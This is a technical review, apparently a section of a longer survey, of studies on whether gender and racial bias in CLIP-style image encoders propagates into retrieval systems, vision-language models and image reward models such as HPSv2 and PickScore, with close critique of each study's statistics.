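Researchers can't work out from theory how much of an encoder's bias survives in a system built on it, so they score the bias in each and check whether the two scores rise and fall together. The two main studies of CLIP, both from 2025, got very different results. One found an average correlation of 0.83, while the other tested 28 correlations and found none that were significant. The usual explanation is training, which is probably part of the answer, since the first study used CLIP unchanged and the second joined it to a language model. The two studies also correlated different quantities.

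Both used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on how large the differences between items are.

### Retrieval with the encoder unchanged

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, studied retrieval, where a model finds the texts closest to a picture or the pictures closest to a text. This needs no further training. They used two of OpenAI's CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, and BLIP-2, a related model from Salesforce. Their main experiment had five steps:

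1. They took photographs of Asian, Black and White men and women from the Chicago Face Database, blended pairs from the same group, and sampled 1,000 blends per group.
2. They put 20,000 English words, each with a human rating of pleasantness, into neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy."
3. For each face, they computed an association score from the 25 most pleasant and the 25 most unpleasant words.
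4. For the same face, they retrieved the 500 closest sentences and averaged the pleasantness of the words.
5. They correlated the two numbers over the 1,000 faces of a group.

The association score is a version of the embedding association test for a single item $w$, with pleasant words $A$ and unpleasant words $B$:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{\text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w, b)}{\text{std}_{x \in A \cup B}\cos(w, x)}$$

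If a face has an average cosine similarity of 0.215 to the pleasant words and 0.220 to the unpleasant ones, and the standard deviation over all 50 words is 0.010, the face scores −0.5.

Seven further experiments reversed the direction of retrieval or exchanged the roles of group and pleasantness. These are the average correlations:

| What the experiment follows | Picture as query | Text as query |
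|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness of ordinary photographs and words (baseline) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Group shown in faces and named in phrases (baseline) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Pleasantness of what a group's faces or phrases retrieve | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Groups that pleasant and unpleasant items retrieve | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The average of 0.83 covers 114 analyses. The first baseline has no groups, so it contributes one analysis per model and direction, or 6. The other experiments contribute one per model, direction and group, or 108. The baselines account for 42 of the 114 and don't measure bias. They test, for example, whether a picture of roses retrieves pleasant words. Without the baselines, the average is 0.82.

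Ghate and colleagues also found large differences between groups in the encoders themselves. In standardised units, the association with pleasantness averaged −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, about 0.45 for White men and women, and 1.21 for Asian women. Each correlation is calculated within one group, so a high correlation shows that the association score predicts which faces in that group retrieve unpleasant words, but not whether the differences between groups reach retrieval. If every picture of a Black woman retrieved text that was less pleasant by the same amount, the correlation for Black women would not change.

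### Two measures from the same cosines

The association score and the retrieval results both come from the same cosine similarities, and the 50 reference words are among the 20,000 that a face can retrieve, so an obvious objection is that the two had to be correlated. Ghate and colleagues anticipate this and reply that the relationship is not trivial, because the correlations differ greatly between groups.

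Association scores need not correlate highly with the pleasantness of the retrieved text. The 500 sentences closest to a face might be close for reasons unrelated to pleasantness, such as words about age or hair, and then 50 extreme words would predict little. But the variation in correlation between groups is weak evidence that anything interesting happens between embedding and retrieval. Suppose the pleasantness of the retrieved text equals the association score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then 0.83 in a group whose association scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and 0.51 in a group where the standard deviation is 0.6. A low correlation may therefore only mean that the items in a group have similar association scores.

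This makes the findings on under-represented groups hard to interpret. With BLIP-2, phrases about Asian men and Black men had correlations of 0.51 and 0.53 with the pleasantness of the photographs they retrieved, against 0.86 for phrases about White women. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too little about Asian and Black men. Yet in one of the baselines, also with BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for phrases about Black women and 0.53 for phrases about White women. The explanation there is that writers usually mention race only when a woman is not White, so "White women" is the rarer phrase. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on word counts from Google's book collection rather than the models' own training data.

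The finding that larger models propagate more bias comes mainly from two CLIP models. In a baseline, the rank correlation between the association score and what the model retrieved was up to 0.88 for ViT-L/14 and 0.80 for ViT-B/32. For pictures of White women, it was 0.88 and 0.78, respectively. But a higher correlation means that the association score better predicts what the model retrieves, which could be true of a more accurate encoder even if its biases were smaller.

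The overlap between the measures also helps the case for causation. Ghate and colleagues concede that their design doesn't fully establish it, but if a system uses only cosine similarities, its bias must come from them.

### Ten encoders and one language model

Ramos and colleagues asked whether a more biased CLIP model gives a more biased system. They measured 29 CLIP models from one suite and kept the ten with an accuracy between 60% and 65%, so that the encoders would differ in bias but not much in quality. They joined each of the ten to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, and trained only a two-layer connector between the two models. The connector learned to turn CLIP's embeddings into input for the language model, first from 558,000 captioned pictures and then from questions and instructions. The researchers used the same training data and settings for all ten.

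They measured bias in the encoders in two ways. One starts from how often the model finds a picture's correct caption among its five best guesses. With $p_a$ for group $a$'s share of the summed success rates and $k$ groups, the disparity is

$$\sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{1/k}$$

Success rates of 60% for men and 50% for women give shares of 0.545 and 0.455 and a disparity of about 0.004. Equal rates give a disparity of 0. The other measure compares each group's share of the 1,000 faces closest to a neutral description, such as "a smart person", with its share of the whole collection. If men make up 60% of those 1,000 faces and 50% of the collection, the skew is $\log 1.2$, or 0.18.

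For the finished systems, they applied the same disparity formula to answer accuracy and caption quality. They also used two measures of whether the outputs exaggerate links between a group and certain words or answers.

Combining the measures and attributes gave 28 correlations across the ten models. The strongest, between the encoders' bias about *ethnicity* and the systems' bias about *skin tone*, was 0.61 (p = 0.06). Most of the others were weak. The disparity formula ignores direction, so a model that favours men and one that favours women can get the same value. Ramos and colleagues therefore compared signed gaps as well. An encoder that worked better on pictures of lighter-skinned people did not reliably give a system that worked better on them, and the results for gender were similar.

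### How much the null result excludes

With ten encoders, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would detect it only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 30 encoders, about as many as Ramos and colleagues measured before narrowing the set to ten.

The 28 tests are more informative together than individually. If all the true correlations were 0.5, about eight tests should have been significant, but none were. The count could easily be lower than eight, though, because the tests share the same ten models and their errors are correlated. I would guess that moderate transfer everywhere is unlikely, but moderate transfer of some particular bias is still quite possible.

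The test is also limited because the encoders in the suite differ in architecture, amount of training data and length of training, but not in the kind of data, which was the best predictor of bias in the earlier study of 131 CLIP models.

Another result from Ramos and colleagues suggests that an encoder's bias score depends on the pictures used to measure it. They clustered a collection of web photographs of people in each of the 29 embedding spaces and found five sets of pictures that stayed together across models: watermarked photographs, sports, music, people walking, and guitars. Then they ranked the encoders by gender bias on each set and compared each ranking with the one for the whole collection. The correlation was 0.59 for the watermarked photographs, but 0.29 for music, 0.16 for walking, −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. The encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall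 had the highest on pictures with guitars.

Some of this is surely noise, since a set could contain as few as 100 pictures. Either way, it limits what any comparison across encoders can detect. If repeated measurements of encoder bias correlate at only 0.3, and repeated measurements of system bias at 0.5, then the expected correlation between the two is only about $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.5}$, or 0.39, even if bias transfers perfectly. A comparison of ten models would usually fail to detect a correlation that small.

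### Do the adapted encoders converge?

Ramos and colleagues have a different explanation. Because the language model is frozen, every connector has to learn to produce input that Phi-3 can use. They argue that, with enough training, the ten systems end up with nearly the same representation of pictures, whichever CLIP they started from, and that the remaining differences in bias are mostly chance.

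To test this, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of pictures in a collection, separately for each model. They then compared the models' lists of similarities, again using cosine similarity. The average similarity between lists was 0.940 (standard deviation 0.017) for the original encoders and 0.994 (standard deviation 0.003) after the connectors.

They call this proof, which seems too strong. Plain cosine similarity is high for any two lists of positive numbers, even unrelated ones. For unrelated lists with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, it is about $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$. If the similarities between pictures average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.125, unrelated lists score 0.94. If training crowds the pictures together, so that the similarities average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.07, unrelated lists score 0.994. These numbers are made up, but they show that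 the rise could come from crowding as well as from agreement. Ordinary correlation between the lists subtracts the means, so it would help tell the two apart.

Even if ten systems really had converged on the same representation, they could share a bias that comes from Phi-3 or from the training data. Two spaces can also be very similar overall and still differ in their gender gaps, because those gaps are small differences between cosines.

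### Earlier studies of fine-tuned models

Doubts about whether bias transfers began with earlier work on language models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites, in its literature review, a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models that found no reliable correlation between bias in the representations and bias in applications.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found correlations but attributed them largely to other factors. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to recognise people's occupations from online biographies and to flag toxic comments. Across 28 occupations, how strongly the model associated an occupation with "she" or "he" before fine-tuning correlated at 0.43 with the gender gap in accuracy afterwards. Across 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", negative associations before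 fine-tuning correlated at 0.59 with how often the model wrongly flagged comments containing the term as toxic.

But the fine-tuning data contain many of the same stereotypes as the original training data, so the two measures could agree even if nothing passed from one stage to the other. Steed and colleagues used regression to separate the two sources. For occupations, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies went with a 6.5% change in the ratio of women's to men's accuracy. A change of 0.3 in the model's original association, about as much as a debiasing method achieved for "nurse", went with a change of only 0.5%. The original model mattered more for toxicity. A change of one standard deviation in its associations went with 3.7% more false accusations, compared with 6.3% for a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the term.

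Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) made the first comparison for models that handle both pictures and text, in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*. They studied three model families, LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, and concluded that bias amplification before fine-tuning is independent of bias amplification after it. The evidence is thin, with few models and mostly one training run for each. They also measured bias in opposite directions at the two stages. Before fine-tuning, they measured how the objects in a picture affect the gender word that a model fills in, and afterwards they measured how gender affects the answer to a question.

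Their retrieval test has a similar weakness. Given gender-neutral captions, all the models retrieved about twice as many pictures of men as of women, regardless of how biased they had been before. But the validation images included 345 pictures of men and 207 of women, so a model with no gender bias would also have retrieved more pictures of men.

### Training is only part of the difference

The studies differ in two ways at once:

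| Study | What the correlation runs across | Training after the original model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghate and colleagues | Pictures or texts, within one model | None | 0.83 on average |
| Steed and colleagues | Occupations or identity terms, within one model | Full fine-tuning | 0.43 and 0.59 |
| Ramos and colleagues | Ten encoders | Connector only | 0.61 at most, not significant |
| Cabello and colleagues | A few models | Full fine-tuning | No consistent relation |

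The positive results all come from comparing items within one model, and the null results come from comparing different models. A model can associate nurses with women and surgeons with men both before and after training, which gives a high correlation across occupations, even if ten such models differ from each other only by noise.

Evidence from language models also suggests that training doesn't always break the link. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure of gender bias, covering 40 occupations, before and after each change to a model. When only the prompt changed, the two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or more in every model tested. The paper also compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further on requests and answers. Bias shrank somewhat, but for Mistral and Falcon the correlation was still above 0.98.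 Instruction-tuning data may contain little that bears on occupations and gender, which would fit the theoretical point that training doesn't change what its data don't address.

In 2026, researchers studying newer encoders mostly asked where bias sits inside a model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, tested models built on CLIP and on SigLIP, a Google encoder trained with a different loss. They asked each model whether a photograph showed, for example, a female nurse, then swapped the gender word and replaced the activations of one layer at a time to measure how much the answer changed. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which joins CLIP to a language model, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the effect on one dataset and the vision layers for about 34%. The vision figure is puzzling because LLaVA's image encoder never receives the question,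 so changing a word in the question should leave the encoder's activations unchanged. The tested models also differ in their language models and connectors, so comparing them can't show whether a more biased encoder makes a more biased system.

### Which result applies to which system

As in the retrieval experiments, the bias of CLIPScore and of data filters that use plain CLIP scores is the encoder's own bias, measured on the pictures and captions they process. The results for guitars and sports suggest that an encoder can look fair on a standard test set and still do badly on the pictures a particular filter processes.

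The LAION aesthetic predictor uses a frozen encoder, as in the experiment with Phi-3, but it has no language model for the embeddings to converge towards. The convergence argument is therefore no reason to expect the encoder's influence to disappear.

The fine-tuning studies are a better guide to PickScore and HPSv2 than the retrieval studies, because both models were trained on preferences, even though they resemble the retrieval case. The fine-tuning studies suggest looking first at the preference data for the source of bias. The same applies to MPS and to ImageReward, which started from BLIP, one of the models Cabello and colleagues examined.

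VQAScore, with its language model, comes closest to the systems of Ramos and colleagues. In judges of this kind, and in reward models such as HPSv3, the later layers can reverse an association. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four recent vision-language models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. For babysitters, the models' internal representations leaned female, but when forced to choose, the models answered "male" for 72–97% of the pictures. Associations with men grew stronger from the early layers to the late ones, while associations with women peaked partway through and then faded. Testing the image encoder alone would not have predicted those answers.

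Neither Ghate and colleagues nor Ramos and colleagues tested a reward model. No one has yet run an image version of the experiment that Christian and colleagues ran for text, which used different base models and the same preference data. They also traced the differences in values to the probabilities that the base models assign to words. An image version would apply PickScore's training procedure to many CLIP models and compare the gender gaps before and after training. At PickScore's training speed, training 30 encoders of similar size would take little more than a day.

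## Experiments that score matched images

Researchers can measure a reward model's bias directly with matched images, which differ mainly in one perceived attribute. They score all the images against the same prompt and compare the groups' scores. If they also score the images with CLIP, they can see whether preference training kept, closed or reversed the gap between groups in CLIP's scores.

Three studies apply this design to reward models for image generators. Abdel Magid and colleagues used three existing collections of matched sets. As part of a larger study of video generators, *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used the image generator FLUX to make pictures of men and women doing the same things. Mannering and colleagues edited photographs of faces, changing one attribute at a time.

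| | Abdel Magid and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Mannering and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Matched faces and scenes | 100 new pictures per description | 16,000 edits of 100 photographs |
| What varies | Race and gender | Gender or ethnicity | 40 facial attributes |
| Prompt for scoring | A trait or an occupation | An activity in a setting | Usually "a photo of a face" |
| Measure | Regression coefficients and average ranks | Gap in standard deviations | Correlation with edit strength |

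### Why the pictures never match perfectly

In an ideal pair, the pictures would differ only in the attribute. For race, it isn't clear what such a pair would look like, because race has no agreed set of visible features to swap. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures in their sets often differ in other ways, such as earrings, facial hair or small details of the background. The pictures in the FLUX test differ more because the generator drew each one separately, so two pictures of a woman baking can show different kitchens.

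These random differences average out. With 100 pictures per description, the gap between two averages has a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations. Cai and colleagues average over 294 combinations of activity and ethnic group, which brings the standard error below 0.01.

Systematic differences in picture quality don't average out. If a generator draws Black women less well than White men, a model that scores quality should give the pictures of Black women lower scores, and the result looks like racial bias. Cai and colleagues had three people check 100 of their pictures, and at least two of the three confirmed the intended attributes in 97. This shows that the attributes are visible, but not that the pictures of each group are equally good.

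Scoring the same pictures against several prompts helps to separate the two explanations. Roughly, the gap between two groups for a prompt $p$ is

$$\text{gap}(p) = q + a(p)$$

where $q$ is the effect of picture quality and other differences that matter equally for every prompt, and $a(p)$ is the effect of associations between the prompt's words and the people shown. Subtracting the gap for one prompt from the gap for another removes $q$. A gap that changes direction with the prompt is therefore good evidence of an association. If the gap is the same for every prompt, it could come from the people or from the quality of the pictures.

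### Traits and occupations

Abdel Magid and colleagues use three image collections. CausalFace contains synthetic faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people at work and in other settings. Most prompts have the form "A photo of a {value} person" or name an occupation. Their supplement lists about 40 adjectives from psychological models of stereotypes, including positive adjectives such as "trustworthy", negative ones such as "dishonest", and political ones such as "liberal" and "traditional". A separate list of descriptors includes "thug" and "exotic".

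They analysed the scores in two ways. The first is a regression for each combination of model, collection and prompt:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \text{error}$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the gender gap, and $\beta_3$ measures how much that gap differs between races. The scores were standardised within each collection and model before fitting.

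In the second analysis, the researchers rank the pictures in each matched set by score, with 1 the highest, and average the ranks for each race over both genders and all sets. Ranks can reveal a small but consistent preference, but they don't measure its size. For example, a group that scores 0.1 higher on average wins about 76% of pairwise comparisons if the random variation within a set has a standard deviation of 0.1. The percentage is the same if the gap and the standard deviation are both 1.

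HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, with White men above White women. The order stayed the same for negative prompts such as "dishonest", so these models did not simply associate White people with good qualities. Abdel Magid and colleagues interpret this as a general preference for White faces and suggest it could explain what happens when developers optimise pictures for these scores. Because the order did not depend on the prompt, it could also reflect picture quality. The results agreed across three collections, which makes that explanation less likely, although the generators used to make the pictures could share a weakness.

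VQAScore, by contrast, ranked images of White people above images of Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. The images were the same for both kinds of prompt, so differences in quality can't explain the reversal. The association could have come from VQAScore's language model as easily as from CLIP's image encoder.

CLIP generally ranked Black people last, whereas HPS ranked Asian people last. HPS therefore resembles ImageReward, which started from BLIP, more than CLIP on race, possibly because the training data of both reward models include prompts that real users wrote, collected in DiffusionDB. The two models may have learned from similar pictures and from raters with similar tastes.

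In CausalFace, occupation prompts produced most of the largest gender gaps. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation, as did 23.4 of the 30 with the largest interactions between race and gender. If most of the prompts named occupations, however, they would make up most of each 30 even if their effects were no larger than those of other prompts. In SocialCounterfactuals, the effect of occupations was weaker, and the largest gender gaps often came from words such as "meek", "poor", "seductive" and "terrorist".

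Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that uniforms and workplaces reduce the face's influence on the score. But their rescaling could have the same effect if scores are more spread out for varied scenes than for portraits.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also compared each occupation's gender gap in scores with the share of women in that occupation, using figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Men's faces tended to score higher for occupations with mostly male workers, and women's faces for occupations with mostly female workers. But men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while women's faces did not score higher for any mostly male ones.

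In the formula above, the relation to the workforce belongs to $a(p)$, so a constant difference in picture quality can't produce it. The general advantage for men could belong to $q$. Neither result identifies CLIP as the source, because CLIP's training captions, the pictures that raters compared and the raters' own expectations could all contain the same occupational stereotypes.

### Four scorers on the same pictures

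Cai and colleagues tested seven ethnic groups and 42 activities, such as baking, fishing and reading. They used FLUX to generate images from scene descriptions, such as an East Asian woman baking cookies in a warmly lit kitchen. In the scoring prompt, they replaced "woman" with "person" so that the prompt fitted images of men and women equally well. They then standardised each model's scores and subtracted the average for images of women from the average for images of men.

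They later trained two more reward models, starting from CLIP, to see whether they could choose the direction of the bias. They used 2.94 million pairs of these pictures, each pair made up of one picture of a man and one of a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same activity. For one model they always labelled the man's picture as better, and for the other the woman's. Both models also learned from 537,660 pairs of pictures without faces.

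| Model | Men's average minus women's | Change from CLIP | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | | |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | +0.68 | below 0.001 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.41 |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | +1.60 | |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | −0.67 | |

HPSv2.0 scores a random picture of a man above a random picture of a woman about 67% of the time, if the standard deviation describes the pictures for a single prompt. If a filter kept the top-scoring 10% of an equal mixture, about 75% of the pictures it kept would show men, assuming normal distributions with equal spread. Men scored higher than women in every ethnic group, with gaps ranging from 0.48 for East Asian people to 0.73 for Black people.

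Cai and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit and amplify social biases from their preference data. That explanation fits HPSv2.0, because raters in its training data chose images of men more often for most activities. But HPSv2.0 did not amplify CLIP's gender gap, which slightly favored women. The average gap in HPSv2.1 and PickScore did not change significantly from CLIP's.

Those two averages combine changes in opposite directions. Compared with CLIP, PickScore moved 0.25 toward women in pictures of Latino people and 0.20 toward men in pictures of Indian people. Both changes remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven groups. The group changes for HPSv2.1 are smaller and aren't significant after it.

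The two models with chosen labels are the clearest evidence that preference data can override an encoder. They started from the same point and trained on the same pictures, and reversing the labels reversed the gap. But real raters are much less one-sided, and these models were apparently tested on their training pictures. It is unclear why the labels favouring men moved the gap more than twice as far as those favouring women.

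### Which CLIP was the baseline?

The column "Change from CLIP" measures the effect of preference training only if the baseline is the model that training started from. Cai and colleagues call CLIP the "shared base model" of HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. They cite OpenAI's original paper but don't name a checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

HPSv2 and PickScore started from OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, so OpenAI's CLIP would be the wrong baseline. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that training HPSv2 changed the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder. Cai and colleagues used the HPSv2 code to train and run their own two reward models. It is therefore plausible, but not confirmed, that the CLIP scores also came from ViT-H/14.

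HPSv2.0 and PickScore started from the same weights, but their gaps on the same pictures now differ by 0.72. Whatever the original gap was, training must have moved at least one of these gaps by 0.36 or more. The difference must come from the preference data or the training procedure, because both models started from the same encoder.

Mannering et al. and Abdel Magid et al. also cite OpenAI's paper for their CLIP scorers, so the same caution applies to comparisons between CLIP and the reward models in both studies.

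### Editing one face at a time

Mannering and colleagues tried to control the pictures more closely by editing existing photographs. They took 100 pictures from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, including "attractive", "young" and "male". They edited the pictures with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that converts a picture into a code and rebuilds the picture from it. Shifting the code let them change one attribute at a time. They made four versions of every face for each attribute, with random edit strengths between −0.5 and 0.5.

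They then scored all 16,000 pictures with the caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the scores with the edit strengths. The correlation for "attractive" was 0.64, so the score tended to rise as the edit made the face more attractive by the standards of the people who labelled the photographs.

| Model | Correlation with "attractive" | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Between −0.27 and 0.27 | Heavy makeup −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33, lipstick −0.31, male 0.28 |
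| LAION aesthetic predictor | Between −0.31 and 0.31 | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35, earrings 0.34, mustache −0.31 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34, bushy eyebrows 0.32 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55, lipstick 0.51 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49, bushy eyebrows 0.48 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45, bushy eyebrows 0.38 |

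(The ranges for CLIP and the aesthetic predictor follow from the fact that "attractive" was not among their five strongest correlations.)

Attractiveness was the strongest correlate for four of the five models with preference training, though for MPS it was practically tied with "pointy nose". Each correlation comes from 400 pictures, so its uncertainty is roughly 0.04. The results for PickScore and HPSv2.1 are more convincing because their correlations with attractiveness are at least 0.37 higher than CLIP's. Mannering and colleagues infer that the pattern appears only with preference training. The size of the difference supports this inference, even if the CLIP they tested is not the exact model that preference training started from.

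For the caption "a photo of a face", CLIP gave higher scores to more masculine faces. Mannering and colleagues describe its strongest correlations as involving attributes associated with women, but the correlations with heavy makeup, lipstick and necklaces were negative, while the correlation with "male" was positive. PickScore, unlike CLIP, had a positive correlation with lipstick, at 0.51.

Mannering and colleagues see no clear pattern in the results for the aesthetic predictor, but its higher scores correlate with blond hair, earrings, arched eyebrows and no mustache, which suggests a preference for feminine faces. This fits an audit they cite, which found that the predictor scores pictures of women higher than pictures of men. The predictor's trained head apparently weights the frozen encoder's information differently than CLIP's text embedding does, which can reverse a gap, as the theory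 predicts.

Bushy eyebrows raised the scores of four models, including ImageReward and HPSv3, which don't share CLIP's weights. The edit itself could be the common cause, for example if it adds fine detail around the eyes. The same concern applies to attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may change other attributes or the picture's quality, and that the editing network may produce better pictures in one direction than the other.

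### Captions and real photographs

To see how much the result depended on the caption, Mannering and colleagues repeated the test for "attractive" with an empty caption, a template based on the edited attribute, and a description of each picture written by the language model Gemma 4. The detailed descriptions tended to weaken the correlation, but it remained positive for PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 with every type of caption.

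ImageReward was the exception, because the detailed descriptions eliminated its correlation, which was already the lowest of the five preference models. Mannering and colleagues suggest this could be because the instructions to its raters put less weight on personal taste. ImageReward also started from BLIP, so its encoder is another possible explanation. Training BLIP and CLIP on the same ratings and repeating the edits would help decide between these explanations.

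Real photographs remove the problem of editing artefacts, but most of these reward models were trained only on generated images, so their scores for photographs may be unreliable. Mannering and colleagues therefore used HPSv3, which was trained on both kinds of image. In SCUT-FBP5500, a collection of portraits rated for beauty from 1 to 5, the ratings correlated with HPSv3 scores at 0.35. The correlation with CelebA-HQ's yes-or-no label for "attractive" was also 0.35. If half the faces had the label, their average score would be about 0.75 standard deviations higher than that of the other half.

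These photographs show different people, so lighting, makeup and camera work can vary along with attractiveness. The edited images are much more closely matched because they keep the person and the photograph mostly fixed, but editing may introduce artefacts that the photographs don't have. A positive result in both tests is more persuasive than in either alone, although only HPSv3 was tested both ways.

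Mannering and colleagues also ran a LASSO regression, which predicts the score from all 40 attributes and removes the weaker ones as a penalty increases. "Attractive" remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attributes, "wearing hat" and "oval face", dropped out at 0.25. This large gap suggests that the other attributes add little to the prediction once the regression includes attractiveness. The fact that "attractive" dropped out last is not new evidence, because with standardised attributes the last to drop out is always the one with the highest simple correlation with the score.

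HPSv3 may also be linked to CLIP through its training data. To choose real photographs for training, *HPSv3* scored candidates with an aesthetic predictor and kept the top 10% in each category, 57,759 in total. If this was the LAION predictor, a CLIP-based score helped determine which photographs HPSv3 was trained to score highly.

### Does HPS favour White faces?

The studies contradict each other on race. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranks White people highest and Asian people lowest. Cai and colleagues found no preference for White people in either version of HPSv2, and version 2.0 gave White people the lowest scores.

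For this test, Cai and colleagues used pictures of, for example, "an Indian person" doing something, and scored them against a prompt that said only "a person". They turned each group's average standardised score into a share with the softmax function, which divides $e^{\text{score}}$ for one group by the sum over all groups. With seven groups, a neutral model would give each a share of 14.3%. These are the deviations in percentage points:

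| Model | White | Black | East Asian | Southeast Asian | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +1.8 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −3.0 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| HPSv2.0 | −4.2 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +2.4 | +3.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | −1.9 | −3.2 | +0.9 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| PickScore | +0.7 | +2.8 | +3.2 | +1.1 | −3.9 | −1.2 | −2.7 |

These numbers are on a different scale from the gender gap of 0.60, so they look small beside it. For HPSv2.0, the shares are 10.1% for White people and 17.4% for Middle Eastern people. The logarithm of their ratio is about 0.55, so the scores differ by roughly 0.55 standard deviations. East Asian people scored about 0.33 standard deviations higher than White people.

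The difference between versions can't explain the whole contradiction, because East Asian people scored higher than White people in both. Abdel Magid and colleagues write only "HPS", but they describe a model trained on the data behind version 2.0. Their result that White men score above White women also fits that version. Cai and colleagues measured a gap in favour of White men of 0.61 in version 2.0 and −0.08 in version 2.1.

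Normalisation is also an unlikely cause. Standardising the scores for a prompt changes the size of a gap but not its direction, and softmax keeps the groups in the same order. Average ranks and average scores can disagree if one group has a few extreme pictures, but this would have to happen across many prompts and three collections.

Differences between the studies' prompts may contribute. Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts about traits and occupations, often with pictures unrelated to the trait. Cai and colleagues used detailed scene descriptions, and FLUX had generated the pictures from almost the same words. When every picture fits the prompt well, differences in style and composition may affect the score more.

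Other details in the pictures seem the most likely explanation. Adding "Middle Eastern" to a description can change not only the face but also the clothes, furniture and lighting, which the FLUX test does not hold constant. A model that gives higher scores to richly decorated rooms would then appear to favor Middle Eastern people. The matched sets control such details better, though still imperfectly.

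Gender could also distort the comparison between ethnic groups in the FLUX test, because the descriptions said "person" without specifying a gender. Suppose FLUX drew men in 90% of the pictures of Middle Eastern people and 50% of the pictures of White people. HPSv2.0's gender gap of 0.60 would by itself put Middle Eastern people 0.24 standard deviations ahead. Consistent with this, HPSv2.1 has almost no gender gap and a smaller disadvantage for White people. Abdel Magid and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over men and women within each race.

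Their design is therefore the better test of whether HPS responds to race, but the ranks don't measure how strongly it responds. Running both versions of HPSv2 on both sets of pictures, with the same prompts and equal numbers of men and women, would show whether the pictures caused the disagreement.

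## Studies of the human ratings behind reward models

Preference training gives an encoder new pictures and people's choices between them, and either could have made HPSv2.0 and PickScore differ on gender. Researchers have tested whether the choices carry the bias by counting who appears in the chosen pictures, asking people to rank faces under different instructions, and training reward models on artificial choices.

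### Men and women in the chosen pictures

Cai and colleagues analysed HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2.0, and Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. They used a language model to extract gender, ethnicity and activity from the prompts, and three vision-language models to classify the people in the pictures. They kept only comparisons that involved one of their 42 activities, which left 28,783 from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic. To study gender, they took pairs with a man in one picture and a woman in the other, and counted how often raters chose each.

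In HPDv2, raters favoured men in 18 of the 26 activities with usable pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, raters favoured women in 11 of the 18 such activities.

The ratings lean the same way as the reward models, since HPSv2.0 favours men and PickScore slightly favours women. But the counts are weak evidence. If each activity were equally likely to favour men or women, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. Counting activities also gives a 51% preference the same weight as a 90% one.

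Some of the choices may reflect what the prompt asked for rather than a preference for men or women. Cai and colleagues don't mention excluding prompts that name a gender. If the prompt is "a man riding a wave" and one generator draws a woman, a rater who picks the man is following the prompt. About a quarter of HPDv2's training prompts are captions of real photographs, and for those the raters could also choose the photograph itself, which should show the gender named in the caption. If more captions mention men than women, images of men will win more often.

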